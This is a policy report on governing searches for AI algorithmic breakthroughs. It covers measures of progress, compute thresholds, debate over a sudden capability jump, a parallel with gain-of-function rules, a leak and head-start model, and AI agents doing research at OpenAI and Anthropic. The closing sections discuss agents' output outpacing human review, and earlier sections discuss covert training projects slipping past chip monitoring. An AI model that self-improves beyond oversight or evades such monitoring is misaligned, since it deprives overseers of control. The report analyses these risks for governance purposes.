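# Governing the search for dangerous algorithmic breakthroughs in AI

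## What an algorithmic breakthrough is and why one could be dangerous

An algorithmic breakthrough is a new method of building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that gives developers much more capability from the same hardware, or the same capability from far less of it. AI companies look for such methods constantly, because computing is expensive and a better method can be worth as much as a larger data centre. Governing the search for methods that could be dangerous means deciding whether to look for them at all, who should do the looking, what limits to set beforehand, how to study a result and whom to tell about it. No company or government has a settled procedure for this, though some parts exist as company practice and others only as proposals.

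### Compute, data and algorithms

The abilities of a modern AI model come mainly from compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training or running the model. Data is the text, code, images and other material it learns from. Algorithms are the methods: the design of the model, the procedure that adjusts it during training, and the techniques developers apply afterwards. Training combines the three to produce model weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model.

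*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the US research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or piece of design knowledge that materially improves AI systems. The definition covers new ways of cleaning and selecting data, but not datasets, model weights, or general knowledge that is already public.

The best-known example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The "Chinchilla" scaling rule changed little more than the ratio of training data to model size. By training smaller models on more data than before, developers could get better performance from the same amount of compute. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a more recent example.

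An algorithmic breakthrough is an insight large enough to change, in one step, what developers can build or who can build it. Nobody has set a numerical threshold for "large enough", and most progress comes in smaller steps.

AI systems also find algorithms for other fields, such as better ways to route lorries or schedule an airline's crews. Those discoveries may matter a great deal, but they do not make the next AI system more capable, so they fall outside the subject of this report. The distinction is sometimes unclear. For example, training consists largely of multiplying matrices, so a faster way to multiply them would count as an algorithmic insight if it worked for matrices of the sizes used in training.

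### Measuring a gain

Researchers express the size of an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method takes 10²⁵ operations to reach some level of capability and the new one takes 10²⁴, the gain is tenfold. A developer can then train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, or keep using 10²⁵ operations and train a model that would have taken 10²⁶ with the old method.

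The measured efficiency gain from a new method depends on the tasks used to test it, and any single multiplier is an average over tasks that somebody chose. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from a start-up that builds coding models, compares the company's training recipe with that of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Magic's recipe was 48 times as efficient on private code, 127 times as efficient on worked solutions to mathematics problems, and only 21 times as efficient on mathematics papers.

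### How fast algorithms improve

The standard measurement of algorithmic progress, now dated, comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It estimates that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. The study covered only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and its data were consistent with a wide range of rates.

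More recent estimates vary much more. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The upper figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by his colleague Aaron Scher. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks, then measured how quickly the smallest training run that could reach each score had shrunk. The median across score levels was 16-fold a year. An average weighted by his own judgement of the levels was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

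The estimates for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, so the method is noisy. The most extreme estimate started from Grok 3, which used an enormous amount of compute, and a rival reached the same level about a week later with far less. One critic objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, another model that used a lot of compute, were driving the whole result. Scher removed both and still got 16-fold and 44-fold. The critic conceded that point but maintained that newer models owe part of their scores to tuning for the benchmarks. Scher expects about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

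Other estimates are lower. Anson Ho, a co-author of the historical study, estimates about tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures of about three- to fourfold, including a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Gundlach finds only about 1.6-fold in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* when data and model size are held fixed.

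Much of the disagreement is about what to count. A study of pretraining misses everything that developers do to a model afterwards, which can add a lot. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general capability scale and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes.

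Data is another source of confusion. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), more from experience than detailed evidence, that a large share of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really better data. Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, adds to the confusion. Ho cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capability for 3 per cent of the compute, but the 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

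Then there is the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, set out to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, and at small scale could find less than 100-fold. Much of the rest came from scale-dependent advances, improvements whose benefit appears, or grows, only in large training runs. (Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example: a technique worth 1.1-fold in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger.)

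The higher estimates are the relevant ones for someone trying to copy an existing capability cheaply, who will use distillation, better data and every available post-training technique. The lower estimates are a better guide to what new ideas achieve by themselves. The pace of progress also varies over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. They used figures that Pachocki (2026) released for OpenAI in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

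### A sudden jump in capability

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have increased their training compute about fivefold a year, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that pace, a hundredfold increase takes nearly three years, which gives evaluators time to refine their tests and legislators time to notice the change. A method with a compute-equivalent gain of 100 would provide the equivalent of that increase in the first full-size run that used it. The tests, safeguards and laws in place would still be designed for weaker models.

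Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how extremely dangerous capabilities could emerge quickly without any single dramatic discovery. If AI systems automate AI research by designing and testing better AI systems, and each improvement speeds up the next, software progress alone could produce such capabilities on existing hardware.

Ho is doubtful because, if much past progress came from running a few scale-dependent ideas in ever larger training runs, many new ideas without more compute may achieve less than the historical rates suggest. He still gives about a 15 per cent chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year once AI systems do the research. A hundredfold gain from a single discovery would be unusual, though not unthinkable. Estimates that Ho collected put the gains from individual post-training techniques at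 5 to 30 times, and Magic reached its roughly fiftyfold advantage by combining the gains from tens of separate changes.

If a jump produced a dangerous model, getting rid of it would be hard. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few are enough to run it. Training also leaves copies of the weights on many machines, and Barnett points out that nobody yet has a way to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted.

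### The spread of dangerous capability

Someone who steals a model's weights gets one working model, while someone who steals an insight gets an advantage in every model they train from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make it more helpful. Anyone who obtained the technique before publication would have had nothing to deploy, but they could have improved every language model they went on to build. Insights are also easy to leak, and the idea behind the transformer is compact enough that someone could learn it by overhearing a phone call.

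The recipient still needs chips, data and skilled engineers, which is a real barrier today. A large compute-equivalent gain lowers that barrier by reducing the number of chips needed. The Chinese company DeepSeek is a partial example. It trained models competitive with leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the compute, at least partly because of better algorithms. Ho warns that if language models become good enough to help novices make biological weapons, and progress is fast enough, those novices will before long be able to afford to train such models themselves.

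People disagree about whether spread is bad on balance. Some techniques improve medical reasoning and others make weapons easier to build, but most insights improve AI in general. Cheaper training lets small companies, universities and poorer countries build systems that only a handful of firms could otherwise afford. Magic describes its own work as a way for a small team without 100,000 chips to compete. The case for caution is strongest for capabilities that a few people could use to kill many, because the benefits of wide access cannot easily offset a single misuse of such a capability.

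### The failure of compute thresholds

Several AI rules use compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which rules or monitoring apply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why legislators find compute attractive to regulate. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need physical sites and a great deal of electricity. Governments can restrict access to advanced chips. Compute can also be counted in operations, so a law can specify a threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The United States also had a reporting rule based on a compute threshold from October 2023 until a new executive order revoked it in January 2025.

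A new idea has none of these properties, and it changes how capable a model trained at the law's compute threshold can be. Barnett considers a stricter regime, so far only proposed, in which states ban training above a threshold, gather all sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and verify each other's compliance. As algorithms improve, dangerous models need less compute, so the states must keep lowering the threshold. Eventually such models can be trained on clusters too small for anyone to monitor, and a covert project (a hidden AI project that breaches a rule or agreement) could train one. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible.

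Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, but he considers tampering with chip monitoring reversible. He also thinks governments would have to restrict some research, as well as large training runs, to hold AI progress back for more than a few months.

The current pressure is to raise existing thresholds rather than lower them, because frontier training runs have been doubling in size about every six months and a fixed threshold covers more models each year. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the European threshold to 10²⁶. That would keep the rule focused on the largest models, but models just below the threshold would keep getting more capable.

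### A worked example

An illustration with round numbers shows how much the rate matters. Suppose that a threshold sits at 10²⁶ operations, and that this is exactly where models become dangerous with today's methods. A consumer graphics chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 3×10²¹ in a year, so the threshold is some 33,000 times beyond its reach. If algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, the number of years *t* until a one-year run on that chip suffices is

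*t* = log(33,000) / log(*g*).

A breakthrough worth 100 divides the 33,000 by 100 and leaves 330.

| Yearly gain | Years until one chip suffices | The same, with a 100-fold breakthrough today |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9.5 | 5.3 |
| 10× | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 60× | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The breakthrough removes about four years at the slowest of these rates and about one at the fastest. A single discovery removes more years when ordinary progress is slow, so a regulator who trusts the low estimates has more time to lose. At Gundlach's rate of 1.6-fold a year, the breakthrough would cut the wait from about 22 years to 12.

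Most people who wanted a dangerous model would use more than one chip. Using a hundred chips would narrow the gap as much as the breakthrough does. With both, a gap of about 3.3-fold would remain. Progress of threefold a year would close it in 13 months, and progress of tenfold a year would close it in six.

The example leaves out improvements in chips, which would bring the dates forward. It also leaves out several limits: a single consumer chip may lack the memory for a model of the necessary size, scale-dependent advances are worth less in a run this small, and the fastest rates rely partly on distillation from stronger models that a covert project might not have. Most of these factors would make the dates later, but none changes the gap between the two columns, provided that the new method delivers its hundredfold gain in small runs too.

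### How a search proceeds, and the decisions it forces

A search is organised work, by people or AI systems, to find new algorithmic insights. In Magic's ordinary commercial search, someone first proposes a change to the model's design, training procedure or data. The team trains three models with the change, using amounts of compute that span a hundredfold range, and fits a curve to the results to predict whether the benefit will hold in larger runs. If the curve predicts that it will, the team keeps the change. The team trains a model at a tenth of full scale every few weeks and one at full scale every few months. The team rejects many ideas because, as Magic found, many changes that improve tiny models do nothing for big ones.

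A small experiment can only forecast what a new method can do. To find out, somebody has to use the method to train a model, called a candidate model. A larger candidate gives better evidence but is also more likely to be dangerous itself, which causes much of the difficulty in governing this research. That is the reason for the proposal to do this work in a restricted environment, a setting with limits on network access, compute, data and staff.

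The result may also be an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Knowing that a breakthrough is possible can be hazardous, as can knowing the method. Scher notes that when one company reaches a new level, everyone else learns that the level is reachable and tries to reach it. If a laboratory announced only that it had found a hundredfold gain and kept the method secret, its rivals would still learn that a search was worth funding.

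Before the first experiment, whoever runs a search for an algorithmic breakthrough must decide whether the expected benefit justifies looking and whether they are the right people to look. They also need to set the largest run they will allow and the result that would make them stop, preferably before promising results give them a reason to continue. During the work, they must decide which colleagues may see the results and how to test a candidate model without letting the model or the method behind it escape. If the method works, they must choose between publishing it, keeping it secret, and restricted disclosure, which means telling only chosen parties. Secrecy can weaken regulation, because a regulator who doesn't know about a hundredfold gain in efficiency will keep enforcing a limit of 10²⁶ operations when the same protection now requires a limit of 10²⁴.

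## Deciding whether to search at all

Few AI companies that look for better algorithms ask whether they should. The question is harder for a group that suspects a dangerous breakthrough is within reach and wants to find it first, so that it can warn regulators and prepare. If the search succeeds, the group will have created the hazard it hoped to guard against, perhaps years before anyone else would have.

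### The case for searching

Regulators can allow for steady algorithmic progress when they set a compute threshold, but not for a jump they don't know about. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a draft international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations. Its drafters estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Someone who found a hundredfold efficiency gain early could tell the regulator to lower the cap before anyone else used the discovery.

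An unsuccessful search is informative too. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such a breakthrough exists and that, if it does, the searchers together would find it at a rate of 0.3 a year. After five years without a find, the regulator should lower that estimate to about 18 per cent.

That inference covers only methods whose benefits would have shown up in the experiments people ran. Gundlach and colleagues, as summarised by Forethought, estimate that the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. The Chinchilla rule made almost no difference at 10²⁰ operations but gives a tenfold gain or more in the largest runs. A team that ran only small experiments would have underrated the transformer and missed the benefit of the Chinchilla rule.

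The searcher also gains time to prepare defences, for example by checking whether existing safety tests work on models trained with the new method. In computer security, "white hat" hackers look for flaws so that the software's owner can fix them before criminals find them. The forum post *In favor of accelerating problems you're trying to solve* uses this practice as a model for deliberately making other problems arise sooner. One reader replied that the strategy would work far better if people knew exactly where AI becomes too capable to control.

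There is also an argument for finding a scale-dependent advance early. Forethought points out that a method that gives a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold gain if it were discovered later, when training runs are larger. Finding it early would produce a small jump followed by gradual growth, which gives regulators more chance to adjust.

People who already do this kind of research often add that others will find the advance anyway. Jeff Clune, who works on self-improving AI at the company Recursive, calls such AI inevitable in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* and concludes that the best thing he can do is help make it safe. Many others are looking. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer, describes several bets on alternatives to ever-larger language models. One comes from Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's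 chief AI scientist, who wants models to predict a compressed description of their data instead of every word or pixel.

Growing compute makes scale-dependent methods harder to overlook, so a deliberate search probably adds less to the total chance of discovery. Forethought imagines a world that reached 2026 without the transformer. With 2026 compute, even a badly built transformer might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, so somebody would soon notice. But if governments capped training runs, undiscovered methods of this kind would stay hard to spot, and a deliberate search would add more.

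A discovery that is certain in the long run may still be 20 years away. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expects the big laboratories not to pursue radically new approaches while larger language models keep improving. If the improvement stopped, he expects them to try proposals they already had. If he is right, outsiders may be searching at a modest rate now and may search much faster later.

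### The case against searching

A laboratory can stop a training run or delete a model, but its staff cannot unlearn a method they have discovered. If the laboratory decides not to search this year, it can still search later, so waiting has some value even for people who think the arguments for and against searching are evenly balanced.

The searchers may also misjudge how many breakthroughs remain. *Why a research ban that seems extreme*, from If Anyone Builds It, a website that argues for outlawing such work, says the number still needed before AI can build smarter AI "could be one" or could be five. A team that plans to stop after a harmless intermediate result might reach the dangerous breakthrough without finding one first.

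A leak from a defensive search would help others reach a dangerous breakthrough sooner. Security measures can lower this risk but not remove it. Even without a leak, rivals may take a well-funded search as a sign that there is something to find.

The comparison with white-hat hackers is weakest when it comes to repair. A software company can fix a flaw on every computer that installs its patch, but no patch can stop people from using a cheaper way to train AI. The available defences are indirect, such as lower thresholds, closer monitoring of chips and better protection against the weapons that a model might help someone make. Many of them are worth adopting whether or not anyone searches, which reduces what a search can add.

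### Byrnes's argument for a sudden jump

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that an especially dangerous breakthrough has yet to be found. He expects "foom", a sudden rise from unimpressive AI to superintelligence, which is AI that reasons much better and faster than people in almost every field.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He regards the cortex, its outer layer, as more or less a single learning algorithm that runs in about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building it must fit into a genome of some 25,000 genes, which also specifies the rest of the body, so the algorithm cannot be very complicated. Yet the same brain design allowed people to progress from foraging to building rockets. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, and Byrnes concludes that at least one powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

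He guesses that the method could reach human level with less than a thousandth of the compute that developers were using on language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ operations, which would put the new method below 2×10²², far under the European threshold of 10²⁵. A handful of chips would be enough. He thinks that once the method was public, tens of thousands of people and organisations could use it, and monitoring large data centres would help only a little.

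Byrnes also expects that getting from the first impressive result to superintelligence will take very little further work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from nothing, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. By the time it could do anything that language models cannot, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. He thinks the last stretch would take two years at most and might need only a single training run.

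In his follow-up, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he looks for support in the history of language models. He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Although he does not consider this strong evidence, he infers from it that researchers quickly get close to the best an approach allows, so a new approach would not need a long period of refinement.

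Byrnes does not recommend a search on the basis of any of this. He wants safety research and testing procedures to be ready while the new method still looks unimportant, and he counts inventing the method as part of the problem. He also complains that researchers who pursue such methods describe their work in safety terms like "robustness" and "controllability", and that most of them believe these descriptions. A funder who wanted a purely defensive search would have to tell these researchers apart from the ones who would actually stop.

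### The replies to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that a weaker version of any new method would come first. Developers would combine it with language models and run it on the large clusters they already have, so the gains would arrive over a longer period. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

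Greenblatt also doubts that a simple idea is necessarily quick to develop. He says a 30-page guide could convey the core of today's language models, but researchers needed many years to develop them. Even for a system like AlphaZero, he estimates that going from the level of a skilled human to far above the best player takes 30 to 300 times more compute. Byrnes answered that adding imitation to a brain-like learner would probably hold it back. He also thinks an unfinished version would do nothing that language models can't, so it would attract little attention.

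The brain may show that a better algorithm exists, but not when researchers will find it. One critic noted that neuroscience is an old field that still has not found the brain's central algorithm, and saw no compelling reason to expect a much better kind of AI within five or ten years. Another commenter offered as a reason that many more people will be able to try as training gets cheaper. A training run with roughly as many operations as a brain performs in a lifetime, perhaps 3×10²³, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 by 2030. Byrnes's own guess is that a better algorithm will take 5 to 25 years.

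The critics have better data on the importance of scale. Forethought cites estimates by Gundlach and colleagues of a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025, but only a 155-fold gain if training runs stay at 10¹⁸ operations throughout.

Even DeepSeek's success with limited hardware fits the same pattern. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the innovations that most improved DeepSeek's V3 model work best at scale.

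If future breakthroughs are like this, a small team with small models will probably miss them, and large developers will run into them as their training runs grow. But all the evidence comes from language models and their immediate predecessors. Byrnes predicts a different kind of algorithm, with a different relationship between compute and performance, so the data make his scenario less likely but don't rule it out.

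This disagreement affects the decision whether to search. If Byrnes is right, a search could succeed through cheap experiments that nobody monitors, and a leak would be catastrophic. If his critics are right, a useful search needs large training runs, which are expensive but easier to supervise, and its results are more likely to arrive in stages.

### The comparison with gain-of-function research

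Biologists face a similar choice. Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen so that it causes worse disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. Scientists do it to predict how viruses may evolve and to design vaccines (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). In July 2026 the United States banned federal funding for the most dangerous kind. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the ban as the first explicit prohibition.

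The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility and resistance to treatment. It bans funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of them, if serious harm to society could follow. An independent body must review projects that could produce one of these outcomes. If a funded project may have entered the banned category, the lead scientist must halt it immediately and report it within 24 hours.

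Opponents of the ban make much the same case as supporters of a defensive search in AI. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to detect and prevent illness. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports the same worry among infectious disease experts. The government holds that some experiments are too risky in any circumstances.

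The comparison holds in several ways. Researchers in both fields create a hazard to learn about it, and the public bears much of the risk. The forum post *Is there a case for AI gain-of-function research?* considers deliberately producing dangerous behaviour in AI models and argues that the temptation to take risks for money or prestige is equally strong in both fields. It considers malicious use probably a greater danger in AI, because a published component would save an attacker much of the work.

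But dangerous AI research is harder to define. The biological list names particular harmful properties, so it does not cover a bacterium that gains the ability to make insulin. A reply to another forum post, *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, used that example and suggested that AI researchers draw up their own list of dangerous functions, such as finding unknown flaws in software. Such a list would not work for a general algorithmic breakthrough, which improves useful and dangerous abilities together. Even in biology, some supporters of tighter regulation fear that the new policy is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

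Biologists can also separate design from production. The U.S. Government policy generally doesn't ban purely computational work, so a scientist may design an organism on a computer without making it. An AI researcher can't separate the two, because the experiment that tests a new training method also produces a model.

Accidents also differ, because an escaped virus can copy itself, while a training method does nothing until somebody uses it. *Is there a case for AI gain-of-function research?* says it is unclear how an accidental release would happen in AI at all. That is too optimistic when a candidate model can act over a network, and people can also leak an idea through carelessness.

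The biggest difference from virus research is in the benefits. Work on a virus may lead to a vaccine against it, but knowing a training method provides no comparable protection. A successful AI search may also prompt rival companies to spend more, whereas a laboratory's success doesn't make viruses evolve faster. And a ban on public funding has less effect on AI, because a better algorithm can attract private money. The biological rules are still a useful precedent for outside review and a duty to halt.

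### A model of the head start

A simple model, whose inputs are guesses, illustrates how the chance of a leak trades off against the chance of a warning. Outsiders find the breakthrough at rate *a*, where *a* = 0.1 means roughly a one-in-ten chance each year, and the searcher finds it at rate *b*. Someone succeeds after 1/(*a*+*b*) years on average, and the searcher is first with probability *b*/(*a*+*b*).

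An inside find leaks at once with probability *p*. Otherwise it stays private until outsiders find the method for themselves, which takes them another 1/*a* years on average. The expected time to public discovery is therefore

*T* = 1/(*a*+*b*) + [*b*(1−*p*)/(*a*+*b*)] × (1/*a*).

Suppose that *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.2. Without the search, public discovery would take 10 years on average. With the search, the first discovery comes after 3.3 years on average, and the searcher gets there first two times in three. If *p* is 0.14, the expected time to public discovery falls to 9.1 years and the searcher has a 57 per cent chance of a private head start. If *p* is 0.67, the figures are 5.5 years and 22 per cent.

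The outsiders' rate is roughly in line with Alexander's estimates in Astral Codex Ten. He gives a 25 per cent chance of an advance as important as the transformer within three years, and the same chance of one as important as deep learning within five. These correspond to constant rates of just under 0.1 and 0.06 a year. Nobody has measured *p*. The values used here, 0.14 and 0.67, are only a low and a high case, because they come from leak estimates for shares of overall progress rather than for a single insight. Those estimates appear in *AI 2040*, a proposal to slow algorithmic progress while training runs keep growing.

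The next table keeps *b* at 0.2 and varies the outsiders' rate.

| Outsiders' rate *a* | Years to public discovery, no search | With search, *p* = 0.14 | With search, *p* = 0.67 | Chance of a head start (low leak, high leak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 86.7 | 36.2 | 82%, 31% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.1 | 5.5 | 57%, 22% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 14%, 5.5% |

A search does little harm if outsiders are about to find the method anyway, but the searchers are then unlikely to find it first. They will probably be first if outsiders are slow, but a leak could then give outsiders the method decades earlier. So people who justify a search by saying that others will soon succeed are also giving a reason to expect little from it.

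The search brings public discovery forward by an average of *pb*/[*a*(*a*+*b*)] years. In return, the searcher gets an average of (1−*p*)*b*/[*a*(*a*+*b*)] years of private knowledge, counting the cases with no head start as zero. The ratio of the first to the second is *p*/(1−*p*), which doesn't depend on either discovery rate. For each year of head start, public discovery comes on average about two months earlier if the leak probability is 0.14, and about two years earlier if it is 0.67.

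The model's assumption that a secret never leaks if it survives the first day favors the searcher. If such a secret instead leaks later at a rate of 0.1 a year, the average head start in the low-leak case drops from 10 years to 5, and the expected time to public discovery falls from 9.1 years to 6.2.

It also assumes that the search has no effect on anyone else. If news of the search raised the outsiders' rate from 0.1 to 0.15, public discovery would come after 6.1 years on average, even with *p* at 0.14 and no later leaks. The extra competition would bring public discovery forward by more than the immediate leaks would. All these times also assume that the breakthrough exists. If it doesn't, the search can still cost money and encourage rivals, though a long search that finds nothing may reassure a regulator.

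A head start benefits the public only if the searcher uses it to reduce the harm that will follow public discovery. If outsiders find the method at a rate of 0.1 a year and there are no later leaks, half of all head starts end within seven years and one in ten within about 13 months. The searcher cannot tell in advance how long its own will last. The most urgent work is therefore work that can be finished in a year and will still help once everyone has the method, such as revising a threshold or testing which safeguards fail on the new models. A company that spends the time building products instead gains a commercial lead but exposes the public to the risk of a leak without reducing that harm.

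Byrnes accepts that a group with excellent secrecy and a large lead over its rivals could use that lead for careful testing, but he expects the group to have months at best for this. If he is right, most of the preparation has to happen before the breakthrough is found, and the group should be able to say beforehand what it would do in those months.

Some of the most useful steps also reveal the secret. Suppose the searcher persuades a regulator to cut a public threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴. The new threshold protects people only if developers know about it, and any developer who sees an unexplained hundredfold cut can guess that someone has found a hundredfold efficiency gain.

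## Choosing who conducts the search

Companies developed most of the methods in today's leading AI models, and their AI systems now do part of the research. A defensive search could rely on these companies, which have the skill and the chips but would profit from any breakthrough they found. A university, a government, an international body or a safety organisation could also run the search, but none of them is as well equipped.

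### Who searches now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company gives a growing share of its own research work to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. By then OpenAI had what it called an automated research intern, which could complete well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

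OpenAI published a second report under the same title in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Researchers also changed which tasks they handed over, so better delegation may explain some of the improvement. Success varied widely by type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

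Finding new algorithms also takes ideas. OpenAI researchers told interviewers that people had come up with the sampled ideas behind the company's GPT-6 Astra model, but that Codex, its coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. They still criticised the agents' research judgement, though one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a similar change. Anthropic is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though it has not reached recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without people. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, and that engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025.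 Volume of code is a poor measure of discovery. In September Anthropic gave a more relevant figure, saying that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, which means that it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision (Campbell, 2026). Some of the ratings behind that figure came from Claude itself.

The best outside evidence on whether all this speeds up progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen people and studying internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as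 they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. Their main measure, an index that combines benchmark scores, has risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes this limit, along with METR's finding that there is no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers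 told METR of "signs of life".

### The advantage of having the strongest models

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers themselves, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If training compute and better algorithms used to contribute equally to progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Better algorithms, in turn, take researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model that gives the two equal weight:

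speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × compute for experiments).

With no extra compute for experiments, tripling the speed takes nine times the labour. Cotra considers two to three times the speed, which takes four to nine times the labour, then raises the labour figure to about ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

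She calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the inputs. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, algorithms would have to improve 1.8 times as fast, which takes only 3.2 times the labour. If the model gave labour more weight than experiments, with an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the speed would take about five times the labour.

These numbers imply that anyone outside the leading companies is at a disadvantage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration becomes clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models, which outsiders cannot use. Even the agents that anyone can rent are expensive in the quantities these companies use. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. A university team of ten would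 need about $6 million a year to match that. A public body is therefore unlikely to find a breakthrough before the companies do without access to their best models.

### Responsibility when AI systems do the searching

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Its data partly support this. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output between January and August, and in the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a human to intervene at least once.

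By October, each researcher's agents averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays of activity a day. Nobody can read that much work closely. An agent told to reduce pretraining loss might try a hundred changes overnight, and one of them might be a dangerous breakthrough, even though no person decided to look for one. A company therefore partly decides whether to search when it chooses what tasks to give its agents and how much compute they may use without asking.

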